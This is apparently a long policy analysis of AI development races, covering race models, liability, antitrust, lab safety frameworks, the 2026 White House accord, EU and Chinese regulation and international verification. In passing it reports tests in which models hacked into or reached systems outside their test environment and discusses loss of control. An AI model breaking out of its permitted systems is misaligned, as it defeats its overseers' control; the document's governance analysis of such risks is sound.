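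Firms that worry mostly about criminals misusing their models are closer to the first game, because somebody else's customers suffer the harm. Firms that fear losing control of their own models are closer to the second. A regulator can't be sure which game a company's board thinks it is playing, so designing the penalty for the first game is safer.

### What rivals know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

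A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Putting e = 1 and μ = 2 into the model's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

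| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When teams have no information about their standing in the race, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut adds to the risk of disaster only if that team wins, which would happen only a fifth of the time with five teams. A team with more rivals therefore has less reason to be cautious, because its caution prevents a disaster less often.

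Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams, so it takes less care as the second team catches up. At full enmity (e = 1), a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

Both results have exceptions. When enmity and μ are both low, full public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. More teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team rarely wins against several rivals. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. In the table's case of two teams with full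 knowledge, halving e cuts it from 42 to 23 percent.

In the model, only the single winner can cause a disaster, whereas the frontier companies of 2026 sold similar AI systems at the same time and any of them could have caused a disaster. The model also has no regulator and no way for a team to check how careful its rivals are. Information about safety could well reduce the danger even if information about capability increases it. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and so makes public debate harder. A sensible compromise would have evaluators publish whether each company kept the rule and what incidents it had, but keep the scores of unreleased models confidential.

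Researchers have since added time and detection to the model. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds. Careful developers bear an extra cost and move more slowly, while careless ones may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. In a short race, the careless developers tend to win, which leaves society worse off. Strict rules can sometimes do more harm than good in a long race, so a drafter needs to estimate how long the race will last.

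*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers discover a developer's carelessness and buy nothing from it that round. Otherwise, developers share the market in proportion to their speed. A careless developer that moves twice as fast as a careful rival gets two thirds of the market instead of half, so the chance of exposure has to be above 25 percent to outweigh the gain. It has to be higher if precautions cost money or finishing first brings a large prize.

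*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their general willingness to take risks did not by itself explain the pattern. Corporate boards may behave differently from people playing a game, but the result suggests auditors should watch the second and third companies at least as closely as the leader.

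Another way to ease a race is to reduce what the winner gains. Under a windfall clause, each company promises to give away a large part of any extremely high profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong's model and finds that firms would benefit from joining in a wide range of cases. The clause would do less to discourage ordinary early releases, where the gain is a few months of sales.

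### Ways to bind companies at home

**A common legal duty** is the most direct solution. It delays every company equally, and the state, unlike competitors, can impose a penalty above 1/q. The duty has to cover every domestic company that could take the waiting firm's customers, including those that resell another company's model under their own name. It also has to survive lobbying. Congress exempted two versions of the 737 MAX when a safety deadline threatened them, and a delay to one AI company's model could create the same pressure for an exemption.

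**Government purchasing** works as a reward. If agencies buy AI only from developers that keep the rule, a company that releases early loses federal sales. In the game, a reward above 1 for holding has the same effect as a penalty above 1 for releasing. The reward is more expensive because the government has to pay it to everyone who complies, whereas a penalty that works is seldom collected. Its effect also depends on how much a company sells to the government. A developer that gets 3 percent of its revenue from federal contracts might give them up for a larger share of the commercial market.

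OpenAI's June plan for federal rules included a purchasing requirement of this kind. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the plan lists the purchasing rule, outside audits and comparable reports as if they were separate obligations, when all three depend on earlier steps that OpenAI does not spell out. An agency can't exclude unsafe suppliers, for example, until somebody has defined and tested a standard for safety.

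**Liability** makes a company pay for the harm its model causes, so it discourages careless releases even where no rule applies. A developer also can't be sure of avoiding liability by showing that its rivals were equally careless. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for lost barges because the tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

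Liability works poorly for the largest disasters because no company could pay for them. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected bill is only $100 million. Victims may also be unable to prove which model a criminal used. Compulsory insurance would help with the shortfall, and a law could reduce what victims have to prove by treating an early release as negligence in itself.

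**Staff and customers** can punish a company faster than a court can. A frontier developer depends on a few hundred researchers who could easily work for a competitor, and Amodei says he uses recruits to spread Anthropic's safety practices. But employees usually hold shares, so a delay costs them money too. Customers have mostly pushed against caution. When Fable 5 was offline, they could switch to GPT-5.5 the same day, and few would have stayed with a safer model that did less. They also have almost no influence over internal deployment, because they can't see it. Both groups can do more to enforce the rule if the law protects employees who report breaches and if evaluators publish their results.

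### Clauses that let a company follow its rivals

Under a conditional commitment, a company holds back only if specified rivals do too. The main safety policies include a reverse version, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival does not match them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, applies if another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger, on these conditions:

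- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- Its own safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

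In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and made competition more central. The new version separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic also dropped its promise to hold a model back, whatever other developers did, until the required safeguards were ready. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still expected to delay a dangerous model if it had a significant lead, but not necessarily after losing that lead.

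Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was vaguer. Google wrote that its use of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

These clauses are more honest than a promise the company would break under pressure. They may also slightly deter a rival from releasing early, since it gets the payoff of 4 only while the other firm holds back. But they let the least careful company set the standard. Suppose testers need 40 hours to break one developer's safeguards, 30 hours to break another's and 5 to break a third's. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the first two could both weaken their safeguards until they took only 6 hours to break, and still be more protective than the third. The third developer could also be abroad, where domestic rules wouldn't apply to it.

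OpenAI reasons that a rival's release has already raised the risk, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before. This is plausible for misuse, because a criminal can switch to the rival's less protected model. The argument fails for loss of control, because a competitor's release of a model that might escape its developer does not make OpenAI's own model any less likely to escape.

A regulator that accepts such clauses should therefore limit them to the kind of misuse that the rival's model makes easier. An outside evaluator should confirm that the rival's model gives attackers the same help. OpenAI's conditions cover how to lower a requirement but not when to raise it again, so the old safeguards should return automatically once the rival has fixed its model.

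### Why an agreement to wait may be illegal

Agreeing to hold is the obvious way out of the two-firm game, but it could break US law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to keep new products off the market for three months reduces what customers can buy. A company can be fined $100 million or more, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

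A good motive is a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that competitors cannot defend themselves by arguing that competition itself is harmful, even where safety is at stake. AI companies would have a better case if they agreed on a test that every model must pass, because courts usually judge product standards by weighing their benefits against their effects on competition. They would have a weaker case if they agreed on a release date, which looks much more like the engineers' rule.

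Antitrust authorities have acted against carmakers for delaying technology together. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete on pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. In both cases the companies delayed safeguards, whereas AI companies would be delaying the product to make it safer, a difference that should matter but that no court has tested.

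Even a public promise carries some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that used investor calls to signal how they would behave if a competitor cooperated. An AI company that announced "we will wait three months if our two main rivals do" might be making the same kind of offer. Addressing the proposal to the government would be safer, because competitors can legally lobby together for a law restricting them all. The vaccine makers' 2020 pledge also avoided the worst of this risk, because each company promised to meet a regulator's standard and they did not agree on a date.

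US law already offers several kinds of cover, which protect different things.

| Route | What it offers | Main limit for a delay |
|---|---|---|
| A statute that sets the delay | Each company obeys the law separately, so there is no private agreement to challenge | Congress or a state has to pass it |
| A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence in antitrust suits for actions taken under a plan that the government sponsors | The government must find a threat to national defence, and nobody has used it to postpone a product |
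| A business review letter | The Justice Department states whether it intends to sue | Customers and state attorneys general can still sue |
| Registration as a research venture or standards body | Courts weigh benefits, and damages are not tripled | Doesn't cover agreements about when members sell their own products |

The Defense Production Act is the most promising legal route to a quick, temporary delay. The government used it during the pandemic to let competing companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Officials must supervise any such agreement, and the attorney general must find that no less restrictive plan would work. A lawyer could argue that the act is meant to help produce things rather than delay them, so the first companies to use it for a delay would be taking a legal risk.

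If Congress gives coordination the legal support Amodei thinks it needs, a narrow antitrust exemption would be enough. It could cover agreements on tests, waiting periods and research limits, but not on prices, wages or customers. Companies would file each agreement with an agency, and it would expire after a year unless the agency renewed it. The agency should also have to admit any developer that meets the standard. Otherwise the largest companies could use a safety agreement to keep out smaller ones.

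### The voluntary plans of autumn 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' July letter, asks for help from outside the companies. Its signers didn't promise to stop work, and their signatures don't bind their employers, so there is no commitment to breach or check. The letter's value is political, because a company will find it harder to tell Congress that a slowdown is impossible when its own engineers have asked for the means to carry one out. Asking the government to act also avoids the antitrust problem that a private deal among the companies would create.

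Amodei's plan followed in September. It has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, evaluators would work inside each frontier company. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic alone made a firm commitment, and only to the first step. Amodei called on governments to require the other companies to match that commitment.

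He proposes to give these **embedded evaluators**, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Such access matters for the waiting periods and research caps because a breach of either would happen inside the company. In the two-firm game, embedded evaluators raise q, the chance of detection. If they raised it from 20 to 80 percent, the necessary penalty would fall from 5 to 1.25.

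But somebody still has to impose a penalty. Amodei compares the evaluators to banking supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Supervisors had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators invited in by a company lack those supervisors' legal powers. They can only report what they find or threaten to leave, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence from METR's October study. A written contract could strengthen their position by letting them disclose publicly that a breach occurred without the company's consent, give a regulator the details, and keep their access for a fixed term even if they criticise the company.

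Anthropic also takes a risk that its rivals don't. If its evaluators find a serious fault, the public learns about it, while a competitor with the same fault and no evaluators looks safer. Until its competitors accept similar checks, a company can lose customers for being open about its faults. The first step therefore depends on the common legal duty more than Amodei's numbering suggests.

On 29 September the White House reached a two-page safety accord with six AI companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump published it on his social network, with the signatures of the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign.

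The text, much of which appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
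2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. The first layer is broader than most release rules because it starts during training. The line about hacking is a response to tests, disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in which their models reached systems outside the test.

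None of the four layers requires a company to delay anything. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If an auditor found that the controls had failed, the company would have to fix them, but it could keep training and selling the model in the meantime. The accord therefore does not directly address the two-firm game.

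The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the government's new AI task force met the signatories. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do. SpaceX now appears in place of xAI, which it owns.

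| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engaged an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Published a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | If possible, convened a committee of independent directors to check whether it is complying |

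Outsiders can easily check the first three commitments, for example by seeing whether a company has named an auditor by New Year. The standards due in January are harder to judge because each company writes its own. Companies commit only to "aim" to hold the board meeting. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one in December and learn nothing from the audit before its next release.

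Side by side, the three efforts bind companies very little:

| Effort | What it binds | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| Amodei's plan | Anthropic, to give embedded evaluators access | The evaluators | Reputation and perhaps staff |
| White House accord | Six companies, to set up four layers of control | An auditor each company hires, its board and the task force | No set penalty; political embarrassment |

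Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. A company that breaches it could still face legal action if it makes false claims about its compliance. If it tells customers that an independent auditor has confirmed its controls when none has, the Federal Trade Commission could treat that as deception, and if the company is listed, its shareholders could sue over misleading statements. A company that openly missed the deadline would avoid such cases.

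The government could make the January standards more useful without waiting for Congress. It could publish all six side by side, ask every auditor to answer the same questions, and set a date for the first reports. It could also ask each company to state what finding would make it postpone a release, which would give auditors a specific promise to check. The companies could answer separately, without agreeing on a common date, to reduce the antitrust risk.

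## Binding developers in other countries

An American law can suspend a San Francisco company that releases a model early, but it has little power over a company in Hangzhou that sells nothing in the US. Opponents of pacing often say it would give China the lead. Whether they are right depends on how much of the American lead a given rule uses up.

### What a delay costs against a rival abroad

Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a US company stopped all capability work for six weeks while its Chinese rivals carried on as before, it would lose about 12 percent of a 12-month lead or 23 percent of a 6-month one.

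Few rules stop all capability work. Delaying only the public release hardly changes the lead in capability, because training continues. Delaying a single training run reduces the lead somewhat more. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay reduced its lead by two to three days, which is less than 2 percent of a six-month lead.

Repeated delays can add up. If a rule slows American progress by a fraction s while Chinese developers keep their old speed, an American lead of L months lasts L/s months.

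| Rule | Speed lost | A 6-month lead lasts | A 12-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 5% | 10 years | 20 years |
| 60-day waiting period | 20% | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Six-week halt for each of three models a year | 35% | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |

The speed losses for the two waiting periods are again based on the assumption that AI's contribution to research doubles every six months. The lead runs out sooner if it doubles faster.

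Repeated delays to public release don't add up in this way, because each leaves development at its old speed.

The lead also shrinks more slowly if Chinese developers make some of their progress by copying American models, because an American slowdown then slows them too. If c is the share of their progress that comes from copying, the lead lasts L/(s(1 − c)). If c is one half, a 60-day waiting period would use up a six-month lead in five years instead of two and a half. Nobody has measured c, but a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, which suggests that c isn't small.

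The same report says that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in cybersecurity. In September an unnamed American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. The change is smaller than the committees' wording implies, because five months is close to six and AISI had already measured a gap of 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks in July. The greater problem is that anyone can download Zhipu's model and, according to the committees, remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. Delaying the release of an American model that can hack this well can therefore keep that capability from criminals only until someone abroad publishes equally capable weights.

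### Conditions on selling into a market

A government can't inspect a foreign laboratory without permission, but it can decide what the laboratory's owner may sell to its citizens. The EU does this for general-purpose AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, require changes and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai). In *The EU can now inspect AI models*, Stan (2026) adds that these powers cover any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, and that the office can fine a company just for refusing to answer questions.

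The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €600 million, but losing the EU market could cost it more. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request. If the provider offers to reduce the risk instead, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.

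The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require permission before a release. The voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they have met these requirements, and those that don't sign it must still obey the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign any of it.

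The EU's AI Office has so far enforced the AI Act mostly by asking developers for information. It sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the riskiest models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models broke into outside systems, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In November it also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to move on to evaluating models, fining developers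 and removing models from the market where necessary.

The incidents exposed a gap in the law. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that a developer's duties run from the start of a large pretraining run until the model is retired. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, pointed out to Soares that the act regulates products placed on the market, so it is unclear what the office can do about an unreleased model. Lawyers quoted by Constantin think the act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the EU cannot punish a company for losing control of an unreleased model in a Californian data centre, although it can punish one for selling a dangerous model in Europe.

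The office is also small, with 145 staff in July, 38 of them in its AI safety team. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. Its largest targets also have the backing of the US government. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

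Even if regulators had more staff and firmer political backing, a market-access rule would have little effect on a developer that can do without the market. In 2024 Meta withheld a multimodal version of its Llama model from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation, and went on developing it elsewhere. If Europe required a three-month hold before release, a developer could still use the model internally and sell it in the US and Asia during those months. To slow development abroad, the rule would have to apply to the developer's conduct everywhere. For example, Europe could refuse any model whose developer had used it to build a successor before completing a waiting period, wherever that work took place. Developers would then have to let outside auditors check their research, and some would rather leave the market.

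Open-weight models are even harder to control, because withdrawing a model removes only the official copy. Demand for Chinese weights is strong. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a commentary on Chinese developers' choices in Europe, reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92 percent when it moved to DeepSeek-V3, and that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. No Chinese model developer was among the roughly 190 signatories of a separate EU code on labelling AI-made content. Chinese developers may have had little to gain from signing, since customers can download their models anyway.

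A regulator can still reach the businesses that use the weights. It could bar companies from selling services built on an unapproved model, and require them to record which model each product contains. It is easier to require these records before a model spreads than to reconstruct them afterwards. The House committees found such records badly lacking in the US, where companies adapt and rename Chinese models before passing them into other products. They compare the spread of these models with that of telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it.

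Criminals won't keep such records, so a rule for lawful businesses would not have stopped the attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in September and October. The committees cite public reports that this attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, running on a DeepSeek model.

### How aviation treats foreign airlines

Aviation regulators deal every day with companies that another country licenses. Their system began with the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO sets minimum standards, and each country generally accepts other countries' certificates that meet them. A country that departs from a standard has to tell the rest.

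ICAO audits how well each government supervises its own airlines. The FAA has also assessed foreign regulators since 1992, which takes far less work than inspecting every foreign airline. If a regulator falls short of ICAO's standards, airlines from that country can usually keep their existing flights to the US but can't add new ones. Mexico was under this restriction from May 2021 to September 2023. The EU goes further and bans some airlines outright, including at times every airline from a particular country.

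The freeze on new flights would suit AI well. It limits the foreign company's growth without cutting off its current customers, and it gives the company a reason to press its own government for better supervision. A country could let foreign developers keep selling their existing models but bar new releases until their home regulator passed an audit.

Aviation regulators with comparable standards sign agreements to rely on much of each other's testing of aircraft designs. They can withdraw that trust. After the 737 MAX crashes, European regulators insisted on reviewing the aircraft themselves before letting it fly again, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. A similar agreement on frontier models between the US and the EU could spare developers from repeating nearly identical tests. Each side should accept the other's test results but make its own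 decision about release, so that one weak regulator can't admit a dangerous model to both markets.

AI lacks the agreed minimum on which all this depends. A first version could cover only what counts as a serious incident, how well a developer must protect its weights, and what access an evaluator needs. Inspectors can also examine a foreign aircraft when it lands, an advantage AI regulators can't copy because a model's weights can arrive as an ordinary download. Even in aviation, an airline that flies only within its own country escapes foreign pressure. China certified its C919 airliner in 2022, and Chinese airlines could fly it at home without approval from the FAA or European regulators.

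### Controls on chips and model access

A Chinese developer that wants no American or European customers still needs computing power. Since October 2022, the US has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and some of the equipment for making them. Chhabra (2025), who works for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to these chips and equipment is the most significant factor the US can control to stop China from closing the gap. Anthropic also credits export controls with protecting the democracies' lead in computing power.

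The earlier arithmetic shows why someone might want to combine chip controls with pacing. If a domestic rule reduces American developers' speed by a share s, and the controls reduce Chinese developers' speed by a share k, the lead shrinks only when s is larger than k. A 60-day waiting period that slows American developers by 20 percent would leave the lead unchanged if the controls also slowed Chinese developers by 20 percent.

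Nobody knows k precisely, but the controls seem to have some effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported in late November that new American limits on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and stronger measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, were delaying flagship models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Because the two measures took effect together, the report can't show how much each contributed. A late release also doesn't prove that the model is behind in capability.

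American chip policy has not been steady, either. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. A drafter who relies on chip controls to offset the competitive disadvantage of a domestic slowdown is relying on a policy that one president can quickly reverse.

The other control is on access to models. Anthropic told the Senate that in September 2025 it had barred users in China and companies controlled by Chinese owners, wherever those companies are based. Such bans are hard to enforce. The House committees say that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models.

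Controls on models can also drive customers towards the products the controls are meant to hold back. The June order that took Fable 5 offline cut off Europeans as well as Chinese users, and Huxiu's commentary gives it as the first reason European companies turned to Chinese weights. A German manufacturer that fears losing access to its model overnight will want a copy on its own servers. A licensing system that gave allied customers notice and a transition period would reduce this leakage.

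Neither kind of control reaches published weights, because running or modifying a finished model takes far less computing than training one. Chip controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, so their effect will probably fade. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief behind them, that the first country to build something like artificial general intelligence wins. If Chinese officials think the US holds that belief, they have good reason to doubt that an American offer to slow down together is sincere.

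### What China already requires before release

Since 2023, companies offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public have had to register with the authorities, though arguments against pacing often assume that Chinese developers face no constraint. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate filings with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The company files its algorithm with the central office and its generative AI service with the provincial office, and must submit a safety assessment with the service filing.

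The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, specifies what the assessment should cover. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The company must check its sources of training data and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer the rest. The standard suggests retesting after each update and calls for companies to look for hidden backdoors.

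This is a stricter gate before public release than any American law imposed in 2026, but it mainly tests for risks other than help with weapons. The standard is aimed at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The 2024 document it builds on lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion and ethnic hatred, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. A 90 percent pass rate makes sense for offensive content, where a bad answer is a nuisance, but it would be useless for weapons, because a single helpful answer to the wrong person could be a disaster.

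Chinese officials do write about catastrophic risks. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) advised companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself, or help with malware or biological or chemical weapons. It included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard dropped the chapter containing the advice. In September 2025 a government-backed committee published a broader, non-binding framework that covers loss of control as well as nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) calls the passage on weapons perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment of that danger. China Briefing describes a 2026 draft standard for classifying the security of AI applications.

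The filing rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering to the public, so they don't slow training or internal research. Enforcement is also uncertain, and the standard's American translators, at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that its stricter parts can survive fierce competition.

Beijing has begun to control how models leave the country. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad but not using it through an interface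 the developer operates. Six days later, an account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

Such a process is in effect a checkpoint before weights are published, and the US has none at that stage. Beijing's reasons appear to be national security and control of valuable technology, and nothing in these reports suggests that anyone tests the weights for dangerous abilities first. But a country with an office that already registers open releases could add such a test much more easily than a country starting from nothing.

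### Agreements between governments

An agreement could reach developers that need neither foreign customers nor foreign chips. The governments made only small steps towards one in 2026.

The US and China agreed in September, during a state visit to Washington, to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other, but it doesn't restrict what either country's developers build. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the US nor China signed, as The Next Web reported. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on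 a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway, joined by 20 other countries and backed by the EU, have proposed a permanent international body to monitor AI safety. The EU also hopes that the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November will make the United States more willing to negotiate. But the president still conducts foreign policy, so a new Congress can hold hearings and pass domestic rules more easily than it can produce a treaty.

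The hard part of any US-China agreement is checking it. Nobody could fine either government for a breach, so the only penalty would be that the other side stopped complying, and that works only if the other side notices. Some activities are much easier to see than others:

| Promise | How the other side could check |
|---|---|
| Not to publish weights above a tested level of danger | Look online and test what appears |
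| To limit the largest training runs | Count chips, watch data centres and power use, inspect on site |
| To hold a new model back from AI research | Inspect computing logs inside the company |

A promise not to publish model weights is the easiest to verify because any breach is public. Each government also has its own reason to want this promise, since neither can control who downloads a hacking model. It would lengthen the time during which holding back a dangerous model in the United States does some good, though it would not slow capability growth at all. The promise about AI research matters most for pacing, but it would require each country to admit inspectors to its most secret projects.

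A two-country agreement wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on gases that destroy the ozone layer restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, and every member of the UN eventually ratified it. As long as the US and its allies supply most advanced chips, they could do something similar by selling them only to countries that accept common limits.

### Pace, pause or press ahead

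Amodei wants the US to slow its own AI development while keeping its lead. He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Under his proposal, the US would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. His September essay limited this to measures that governments could agree on and verify.

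Lifland, of AI Futures Project, writes that the US should pause AI research as soon as possible, before negotiating with China, to gain time and show that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race, and try to slow China down as well.

The Trump administration opposes international regulation because it believes regulation would hold back innovation, and Trump has called the existential risk from AI a "hoax". Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. There is a serious case for this view. Falling behind in cyber defence or military technology could do great harm and be hard to reverse, any particular delay may bring little benefit, and a rival that promises to slow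 down may be lying. The administration has nonetheless held back individual models and set up the hotline, so it seems to object mainly to rules that would slow development in general.

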